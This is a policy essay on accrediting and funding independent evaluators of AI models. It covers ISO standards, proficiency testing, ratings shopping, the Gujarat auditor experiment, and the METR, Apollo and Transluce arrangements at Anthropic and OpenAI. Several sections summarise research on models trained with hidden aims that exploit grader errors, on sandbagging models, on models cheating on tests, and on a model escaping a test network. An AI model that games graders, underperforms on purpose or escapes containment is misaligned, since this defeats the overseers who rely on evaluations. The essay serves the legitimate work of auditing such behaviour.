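An evaluator first applies for a scope of accreditation, the list of tests it wants approval to run. For example, a cyber evaluator might apply to measure how often an AI agent completes attacks on simulated company networks, using a stated method. A scope of "AI safety" would be too vague to assess. Accreditation for the cyber test would not cover tests for virology or hiring bias.

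Assessors then review the applicant's documents. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the form that NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, uses to review organisations that certify how companies manage AI. The applicant lists its documents and fills in one column of a checklist, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. The form has space for two rounds of responses after the initial review, presumably because first submissions tend to have gaps. A cyber evaluator's documents would have to cover how it chooses token budgets, isolates the model and scores suspected cheating. The scoring of suspected cheating can decide the result, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, so assessors should insist on a scoring rule that the evaluator wrote before seeing any results.

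Next, assessors watch the applicant do a real job. In 2025 UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, was observing audits of AI management in the UK, the US, China and India. An assessor watching a cyber evaluation could ask the staff to prove that the model can't reach the internet. That check would have exposed the fault behind Irregular's incident in 2026. However, the applicant knows about the observed test and can send its best people.

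A proficiency test is harder for an evaluator to manipulate, because the organiser gives several evaluators the same item and compares their results with a reference value. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation for all, part or none of the requested scope. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, requires this separation.

After approving an evaluator, the accreditation body continues to check it through repeat visits and further proficiency tests, a process called surveillance. ISO/IEC 17011 allows up to two years between visits and five years for a full cycle. That schedule suits a laboratory that tests electrical cords, but AI capabilities can change much faster. In AISI's cyber tests, a model first beat the hardest network only eight months after one first beat the small, weakly defended network. An accreditation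 body for AI evaluators should therefore also reassess them after important changes, such as a key expert leaving or models starting to defeat the evaluator's main test.

If the accreditation body finds a serious problem during surveillance, it can suspend the evaluator, withdraw its accreditation or reduce its scope. For example, an evaluator that let a model escape from a test network could lose its accreditation for cyber evaluations but keep it for testing hiring software.

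### Which standard fits which work

The accreditation body judges each applicant against an international standard for its kind of work:

| Standard | Whom it covers | What it mainly demands | AI work it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Valid methods and a stated uncertainty for each result | Hacking success rates, virology questions, impact ratios |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Consistent professional judgement | A review of a risk report or a training run |
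| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Sound decisions on whether a product meets a requirement | A certificate for a hiring tool |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Auditors who understand AI, and enough time for the audit | A certificate for a developer's internal procedures |

Most of the evaluations described so far are laboratory work. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to inspection because they depend on judging an argument, so METR might need accreditation under both 17025 and 17020 to cover all its work. Product certification needs a published requirement, and none exists for how much risk of losing control of AI is acceptable.

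The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from accountancy. It doesn't require accreditation, though accreditation under any of the standards in the table might help an auditor show competence.

National accreditation bodies already use these general standards in other industries. NABCB's *News Updates May 2026* (2026), for example, lists schemes for inspection bodies under 17020 and for management-system certifiers under 17021-1. Accreditation bodies could therefore extend existing schemes to AI, but the technical details are missing, such as what counts as a valid method for measuring whether a model can hack.

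### What a management-system certificate leaves untested

In AI, accreditation is most developed for certifiers of management systems, the procedures a company uses to run its AI work. These certifiers audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, that standard covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement.

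ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the extra rules for certifiers, in July 2025. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links its specific criteria for auditors' competence to the newness of the market. Its contents pages also list conflicts of interest, surveillance and suspension, and 14 of its 31 pages cover how to calculate the length of an audit. This emphasis makes sense because a certifier that can choose how long its audits take can win clients by offering quick ones.

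A certifier can do all this properly without finding out what the company's models can do. For example, a developer's procedures might require an annual bias test that pools applicants from every job. The developer runs the test, records a ratio of 0.90 and reviews the result on schedule. The certifier could confirm that the developer followed every step, even if pooling the applicants had hidden serious bias in particular jobs. The certificate also wouldn't show whether the developer's models can break into a network or help someone grow a pathogen.

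The word "accredited" can mislead buyers because accreditation here doesn't require an outsider to test the model. UKAS accredits the certifier, the certifier audits the company's procedures, and the company tests its own model. ISO says 42006 can be part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products under 17065, but that scheme would have to supply the product tests.

Evaluators can also have their own management systems certified. The British government policy paper *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most feasible near-term way to raise quality, because AI assurance firms' services vary so much that common competence requirements would be hard to write. The certificate would show that a firm works consistently, but a firm that always gives models too few tokens will still underestimate their capabilities.

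### A worked proficiency test

Proficiency tests look at the results themselves. Suppose an accreditation body gives ten cyber evaluators the same model and the same simulated network, and asks how often the model breaks in. The organiser's reference value is 60%, and it accepts a spread of 5 percentage points. It scores each evaluator as follows:

z = (reported result − reference value) ÷ accepted spread

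An evaluator that reports 45% gets:

z = (45 − 60) ÷ 5 = −3

By the usual convention, a z-score is satisfactory if its absolute value is 2 or less, a warning if it is between 2 and 3, and unsatisfactory if it is 3 or more. After an unsatisfactory score, the evaluator would have to find the cause and probably take another test to keep that part of its scope.

Scores of +3 and −3 count the same under the formula, but they reflect different mistakes when the test measures a dangerous ability. An evaluator who scores −3 has underestimated what the model can do and might help a dangerous model reach the public. An evaluator who scores +3 has probably counted cheating as success. An accreditation body could reasonably be stricter about low scores.

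Chance can also produce a bad score. If the evaluator made only 20 attempts, a score of 45% means nine successes. Over 20 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% will score at least 15 points too high or too low about one time in four, so about a quarter of competent evaluators would fail. With 96 attempts, only about 0.3% would fail. At the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range, 96 attempts would cost each evaluator about $16,000, so the organiser should set the number of attempts and help small evaluators pay for them.

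### Why the reference value is hard to find

A chemistry laboratory can test its skill on a sample with a known amount of lead, but an AI model's success rate is less stable. Fathom notes that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance. If the developer updates the model during the trial, the evaluators are no longer testing the same version. A model with downloadable weights avoids this, since every evaluator can keep an identical copy, but the best such models are some months behind the leading ones.

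The reference value also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A proficiency test measures how well an evaluator does this, which clients need to know, because a weak evaluator will get a low score from a strong model. But the 60% is only the best result so far. If a better team later got 80% from the same model, an evaluator that had matched the old reference would have a z of −4 against the new one. Organisers sometimes use the participants' average as the reference, which would be worse here, because ten evaluators with the same poor software would all pass.

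An organiser can score an evaluator's work on virology questions or timed software tasks, but not its conclusion that the risk of losing control of a model is "low", because nobody knows the right answer for catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring inter-rater reliability, which is how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Wide disagreement would be a good reason to distrust a verdict, but agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, since the auditors may have all missed the same thing.

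### Models with planted flaws

An accreditation body could test evaluators against known answers by preparing models with deliberate flaws, mixing them with sound ones and asking evaluators to tell them apart. Without the sound models, an evaluator could pass by calling every model dangerous.

The organiser could start with bias, which would take the least work to test. It could invent hiring records in which a tool disfavours women in one job and men in another, so that the ratio of their selection rates across both jobs is exactly 1.00. An evaluator that reported only this pooled ratio would fail. For biology, the organiser could train a model to hide harmless laboratory knowledge unless the user enters a password, and check whether the evaluator can extract it. For loss of control, it could give a model a hidden aim and check whether the evaluator finds it.

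Researchers have tried the last two ideas, although not to accredit anyone. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly aim for high scores from the programs that grade a model's answers during training, including by exploiting those programs' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, and the team that could only question the model did not. An accreditation body would therefore have to give every applicant the same access, or its results would reflect the applicants' access rather than their competence.

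In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. This suggests that an accreditation body shouldn't yet approve anyone to certify that a model isn't sandbagging, however good the applicant's other work is.

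The test needs enough models that an evaluator is unlikely to pass by guessing. An evaluator that tossed a coin for each model would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 right only about 0.6% of the time. The organiser would also need new models for each round, because evaluators talk to one another, and should not buy the models from a developer whose products the applicants test.

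The main objection to testing evaluators on planted flaws is that these flaws may not resemble natural ones. A hidden aim that researchers train into a model in a few weeks could be easier to find than one that emerges by itself, or harder, because somebody designed it to be hidden. Passing the test would therefore not prove that an evaluator can find real scheming. Accreditors would still have a good reason to refuse an evaluator that missed a flaw others found with the same access.

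### One general licence or several narrow ones

Under accreditation by domain, each evaluator needs to pass only in its own field. A single licence for "AI evaluators" would be simple for clients to understand, and evaluators would pay for only one assessment. But it would either force a virology laboratory to prove that it can attack networks or set a standard too general to show much about skill in virology or network attacks.

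Accrediting evaluators for narrow fields requires the accreditation body to have its own experts in each one. When SB 813 still included a standards commission, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge methods across healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and every other field. Legislators removed the commission, but the Government Operations Agency now faces the same problem when it judges applicants. Narrow accreditation also leaves no one responsible for harms that cross fields, so the lead evaluator needs some form of approval too.

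Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which everyone would first qualify in a foundational tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Individuals could then earn specialty endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control (keeping a model safe even if it has bad aims), information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality management, and governments could require it when they buy AI services. People without accreditation could still help with limited tasks such as technical analysis.

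The proposed accreditation scheme would give bias, cyber and biology specialists a common understanding of evidence and conflicts of interest. Its list of possible endorsements doesn't include discrimination, though, so it would need at least one more to cover the evaluation work that American law already requires. Accreditation that depends on particular staff can also become worthless when one person resigns. A small biosecurity evaluator may have only one or two people who can run its tests, so if one leaves, the accreditation body should reassess the team or suspend its accreditation for those tests.

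### The dispute over SB 813's entry requirements

The Business Software Alliance complained in August 2026 that SB 813 let an organisation become an IVO without any of the following:

- a minimum amount of experience in assessing AI
- a record of comparable work
- accreditation under a recognised framework
- independent validation of its methods

The bill also gave the state agency no criteria for deciding whether an applicant's benchmarks and methods were technically sound. The Alliance argued that the state's designation would still impress customers and courts.

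These are fair points about the text, although the Alliance's members have an interest in them. The members include AI developers that might face the audits and the accounting firm EY, which would find it easier to show long experience than a new laboratory would.

Supporters of flexible criteria reply that technology changes faster than legislation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), analysing an earlier version of the bill, quotes a warning from the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, that technical requirements written into a statute could become obsolete before they took effect. The group preferred that a standing commission write and update the standards. The final law has no such commission, so the argument is a weaker defence of it, although the agency can still revise its criteria for auditors.

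Strict entry rules could also keep out the people the system needs. Nobody has carried out the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, so requiring comparable experience would exclude everyone or favour firms with experience in something else. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has similar concerns about certifying evaluators' methods, which could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, make methods harder to change as the field improves, and be too expensive for small firms. Under Common Criteria, the security scheme described earlier, certification took six months to a year on average, and many companies decided against it because of the cost.

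Most of this disagreement is about using experience and paperwork as signs of competence. A proficiency test would measure competence more directly. A two-year-old laboratory could pass where a famous firm failed, and neither would have to use a particular method. California's agency could require applicants to pass such a test in every domain they want to assess. New evaluators could start with a provisional designation for a single domain. This approach would meet the Alliance's demand for objective qualifications without requiring the long record it also wants.

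### Too few people to accredit

Accreditation can identify competent evaluators, but it can't quickly produce more of them. The British roadmap estimated that 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market employed about 12,500 people, but third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market, and most of the work has little to do with the most advanced models. Firms reported difficulty finding people who knew machine learning as well as law, governance and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

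Illinois's regulator could face this problem. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) question, as Latham & Watkins does, whether accounting firms or specialist laboratories are ready to audit AI developers. They point out that no professional board will admit or discipline the auditors. They overstate the law when they claim it forbids the research relationships many laboratories have with developers, because the Act bans a financial interest, and some research relationships involve none. Their company sells AI assurance, so they hope to fill the gap they describe.

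Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting evaluators from universities, where many researchers already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. They also worry that an evaluator earning a modest fee could face a ruinous lawsuit over a system used by millions, and might sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous models. They suggest legal protection for evaluators that act in good faith and follow established practice. This would increase the supply of evaluators, but a legislature would need to ensure that somebody remains liable when a careless evaluator approves a dangerous system.

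### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

Evaluators have written a standard for their own work, AEF-1, without waiting for governments. Brundage and colleagues summarise it as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and restrictions on publication. They want independent watchdogs to check whether published assessments meet it.

AEF-1 would help a reader notice that an evaluator had only a week with a model or that the developer could veto its report. It is much less useful for judging competence, since an evaluator could disclose these limits and still run a poor test. It also can't replace accreditation, because nobody outside the profession would decide who had broken the rules or what the consequences should be.

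Government institutes are also working on methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Britain and the US, released its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. The network describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI and aims to develop internationally recognised ways to measure advanced AI. An accreditation body could eventually use that work to decide what counts as a valid test.

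### Schemes in Britain, the US and the EU

Britain has moved first on management systems. UKAS granted its first accreditation for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, to BSI, the British standards and certification company. BSI was one of seven certifiers in the first group of UKAS's pilot, and 12 more joined in a second group. The pilot has ended, and UKAS now takes applications routinely. It has also extended the accreditation of PECB, a company that certifies professionals, to cover its certificates for lead auditors of AI management systems. As of September 2025, the government had found no AI assurance certificates from UKAS-accredited organisations.

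For evaluators more broadly, the British government decided to develop a profession before accrediting firms, because it considered the market too immature for accreditation to work well. A consortium launched in June 2026 will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information evaluators need. techUK's *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* (2026) calls these the building blocks of a future professional certification scheme. The scheme is therefore unlikely to issue certificates before companies choose their auditors for Illinois.

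The US has private accreditation but no federal licence for AI evaluators. BSI (2026) announced in March that ANAB, an American accreditation body, had approved it for ISO/IEC 42001. According to the California committee's analysis, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have a federal centre license IVOs, set their qualifications, and suspend or remove those that broke the rules. The bill would also require large developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) also proposes formal accreditation with minimum benchmarks, under direct government oversight.

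The companies in the White House Accord will have no such licence to look for when they choose their auditors. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit those auditors. Desai's company was in UKAS's first group and sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if the government required accreditation.

The EU has the strongest system for checking evaluators' competence, but it mainly covers evaluators of high-risk systems. To become a notified body, an organisation must tell a national authority which types of AI system it can assess. It can support its application with an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, with other evidence of competence. The Dutch accreditation body has also accredited BSI to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice doesn't require outside evaluators to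 be accredited, so the developer is the first to judge whether its evaluator is competent.

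## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they test

An accredited evaluator with excellent methods can still write a report that is too kind to its client. Nobody has to offer a bribe for this to happen, because a company that arranges its own evaluation can influence the evaluator in at least five ways:

- It chooses the evaluator, so an organisation known for harsh reports may get less work.
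- It pays the fee and can give the next contract to somebody else.
- It can hire the evaluator's staff, who may not want to offend a future employer.
- It controls access and can keep the evaluator away from the worst evidence.
- It may edit the report before anyone else reads it.

A rule against one form of dependence on developers leaves the others in place. METR, for example, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. But it couldn't do much of its work without the access those companies give it to unreleased models. Even an evaluator that charges nothing has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer.

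Koivula and Tlaie illustrate the danger of fees with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also describe a less obvious conflict of interest. Evaluators recruit from AI companies, and a recruit may still own shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell.

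A developer can also try to buy the evaluation company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a rule that stops individual evaluators from taking jobs at a client would not cover an offer to buy their company.

### How shopping biases honest results

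Published results can be biased even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model's true safety score is 70 out of 100 and the company wants a report with a score of at least 75. Evaluators are right on average, but their individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. One evaluator would give the model 75 or more about 31% of the time. If the company hires three and publishes only the best report, its chance of getting at least one such score is:

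1 − 0.69³ ≈ 67%

The best of the three scores would average about 78, eight points above the truth.

Economists have studied this problem in credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds pay agencies to judge the risk of default. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built a model in which each agency gives an unbiased rating but the issuer decides which ratings to publish. Investors who take the published ratings at face value overestimate the bonds' quality. The bias grows with the complexity of the asset, because agencies disagree more about complex assets and the issuer gains more by choosing among their ratings. In the example above, if evaluators' scores varied by only 3 points, a company that hired three evaluators would get at least one score of 75 or more 14% of the time.

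This problem matters more for tests of catastrophic risk, where competent evaluators can disagree widely, than for a hacking test with a clear success rate.

More competition between evaluators may not help. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro show that adding a second credit rating agency can make ratings less useful, since it gives the issuer another rating to choose from. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found some evidence of this effect. As Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Governments that want a bigger market of AI evaluators should therefore first decide who chooses among them.

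Some shopping for favorable evaluations is already visible in AI. In New York, several auditors of hiring software had clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. A public register could expose this if companies had to enter each evaluation before it began and explain any that produced no report. It wouldn't catch a company that asks around beforehand and hires the evaluator with the most lenient methods.

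### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, leaving the rest under the old system. The new rules made four changes:

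1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. Independent technical staff made back-checks, returning to a random sample of the audited factories to measure the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

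Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would satisfy the regulator without measuring the smoke.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The same auditors reported more truthfully on factories under the new rules than on factories under the old ones, so the improvement didn't simply come from bringing in more honest people. Whether auditors told the truth depended on who paid them and who might check their work.

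The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. This average effect is modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

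### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy because it requires neither many evaluators nor an agreed way to measure risk.

Random assignment requires several evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but a regulator that wanted a test for scheming might find only two or three qualified organisations. If one had a conflict of interest and another was busy, at most one would be left. The regulator could still choose the evaluator itself, which would at least stop the company from rewarding leniency. It could also randomise a smaller part of the evaluation, such as which transcripts a second team reads.

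Back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second inspector at a chimney uses the same sort of instrument and should get a similar reading, but METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that two honest teams could have published very different numbers. For a hacking test, a second team could repeat the runs under the same written rules. For a judgement that the risk of losing control is "low", it could only check whether the evidence exists, whether the report describes it fairly, and whether the evaluator left out any inconvenient evidence.

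Dishonesty would probably also take a different form. An AI evaluator has little need to invent a number when it can get a flattering result by giving the model too few tokens or by ending the search for problems early. A back-checker who repeated the test with the same settings would get the same result, so the back-checker also needs the freedom to use more tokens and search for longer.

The factories cleaned up because the reports went to a regulator that could punish them. If AI companies' reports go to no one with that power, more honest testing could improve the reports without changing the models.

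### How large a penalty has to be

Back-checks deter false reports only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an honest report would cost an evaluator $2 million in future fees because the client would go elsewhere. Each report has a 10% chance of a back-check, which would detect a false report half the time. The chance of getting caught is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, so the penalty has to satisfy:

0.05 × penalty > $2 million, so penalty > $40 million

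The regulator can change any part of this calculation:

| Change | Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $40 million |
| Better back-checks that detect 90% of false reports | 9% | About $22 million |
| Back-checks of half of all reports | 25% | $8 million |
| Honesty costs only $200,000 in future fees | 5% | $4 million |

Few evaluators could pay $40 million. METR, one of the best funded, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, and the penalty would take more than half of that. A small evaluator would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount, so raising its fine from $10 million to $40 million might not deter it any further. If the most an evaluator can lose is $5 million, including the value of its accreditation, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 40% to deter false reports. If back-checks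 detect half of the false reports they examine, the regulator would have to back-check more than 80% of all reports.

Large penalties would also deter honest evaluators. If a back-check wrongly condemned 4% of honest reports, each report would carry a 0.4% chance of a $40 million penalty, an expected cost of $160,000. Evaluators of the most uncertain risks would face the most false accusations and might sensibly stop doing the work.

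Reducing the temptation is usually better than relying on a large penalty. If a regulator or a fund assigns the work, the company can't take its $2 million elsewhere, so the penalty can be much smaller. For an evaluator that charges no fee, the $2 million would represent the value of continued access, which central payment doesn't protect.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Assessors embedded at a developer rely on it for desks and computers as well as access, so their contract terms matter more than they would for an ordinary test.

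METR takes no payment for its work at Anthropic, nor does Transluce for its work at OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its autumn assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs.

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially. This wouldn't rule out every commercial interest. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, helps businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on a popular model could hurt its other work. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before approving them. It is sensible to check for conflicts, but here the company being evaluated does it.

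OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and its client. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is easy to justify while engineers fix a security flaw, but a report is much less useful if it appears after the next model's release.

The companies differ most clearly over redaction. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the details of Anthropic's October announcement, while Apollo and Transluce have described their terms with OpenAI:

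| Evaluator | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about it | Another limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What kind of material Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified | METR can't reveal the redacted material while criticising the redaction |
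| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Apollo needs confirmation of what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

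Anthropic has also given up any right to veto METR's reports under the new arrangement.

The limit on what Apollo can publish from employee discussions could matter a great deal. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

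Transluce's restriction is more serious for the public, because an unreleased model can do harm inside the company. The full findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets Transluce bypass the staff it is assessing, but only by appealing to others within the organisation.

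All three contracts improve on the terms of METR's first pilots, which covered GPT-4 and an early Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR ran these pilots under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found. It also asks readers not to describe the pilots as audits.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR tested the value of these rights on November 5, 2026, when it published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

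METR opened the report by saying that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed this material because it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

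Readers learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they could not examine most of the best evidence for METR's conclusions on risk. They had to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR admitted considerable uncertainty.

Companies had redacted much less from earlier reports. In METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026, redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from any omissions noted in the report. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it could have vetoed the whole review. A contract that gives the evaluator weak rights can still produce an unredacted report if the evaluator sees little that the company needs to hide. Deeper access will probably lead to more redactions because the evaluator sees more secrets.

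In its October announcement, Anthropic promised to limit redactions to narrow categories, but METR wrote in its November report that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The work began in August, before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. METR's next report from inside Anthropic will be a better test of the promise.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, has since requested the unredacted report. Anthropic declined on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive. In his reply the same day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee responsible for scrutinising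 AI.

Byrne's distinction is sound. Anthropic's explanation justifies withholding evidence from competitors, but not from a committee that keeps the report confidential. The company could still worry about leaks, but it has already accepted that risk with METR. A contract could avoid the dispute by naming a public body that always receives the full report.

### Whether METR is too close to the companies

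In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent nor large enough for that role, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges criticises METR's independence on these grounds, pointing out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules.

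METR says that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any remaining ones in its reports. It has also published findings that an evaluator who only wanted to please friends at these companies would probably have left out. Three-week exercises at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October each found new weaknesses in the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But social ties could still affect an evaluation in ways that readers can't see, such as when an evaluator avoids asking a friend an awkward question.

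Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues more broadly that if evaluators publish their evidence, companies will find it much harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Her argument is persuasive when a report includes its evidence, but it is much less reassuring about the November report, from which Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal powers and works at the company's invitation. Anthropic's later promise not to veto reports addresses part of the problem, but the company could still decline to invite METR back. Replacing METR's staff with people from outside the industry wouldn't change this, and it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests, since the field is small and they have often worked together.

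### OpenAI's promise of employee-level access

The agreements OpenAI announced in November gave outside evaluators much less access than Sam Altman had promised in September. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

NPR reported the objections of Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow access: only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from reporting bad news about a manager.

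At Anthropic, METR's six people have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list and could obtain official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

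These replies show that the pilots are worth running, but not that OpenAI has kept its promise. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the voluntary programme and thinks it plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House Accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The details aren't final, so OpenAI could still meet that pledge.

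### Who should pay, and who should choose

Anthropic acknowledged when it announced its partnership with Accenture that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Proposals for one differ mostly in whether companies can stop paying and whether they can choose which evaluators they pay.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this at about $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, which they say is in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would rotate evaluators who had worked with one company for a set period, give all evaluators a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliated.

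Six companies paying at those rates would raise $60 million to $300 million a year, far more than the €9 million the European Commission offered for its entire tender. The fund would also keep an evaluator's income from depending on the goodwill of any one client, as the central payment did in Gujarat. However, companies could leave the fund after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, but the Forum's members are the companies that the fund's evaluators would test. The nonprofit's board would therefore need a majority of people with no ties to those companies.

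A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. The fund could reduce this time by having the old and new evaluators work together on one assessment.

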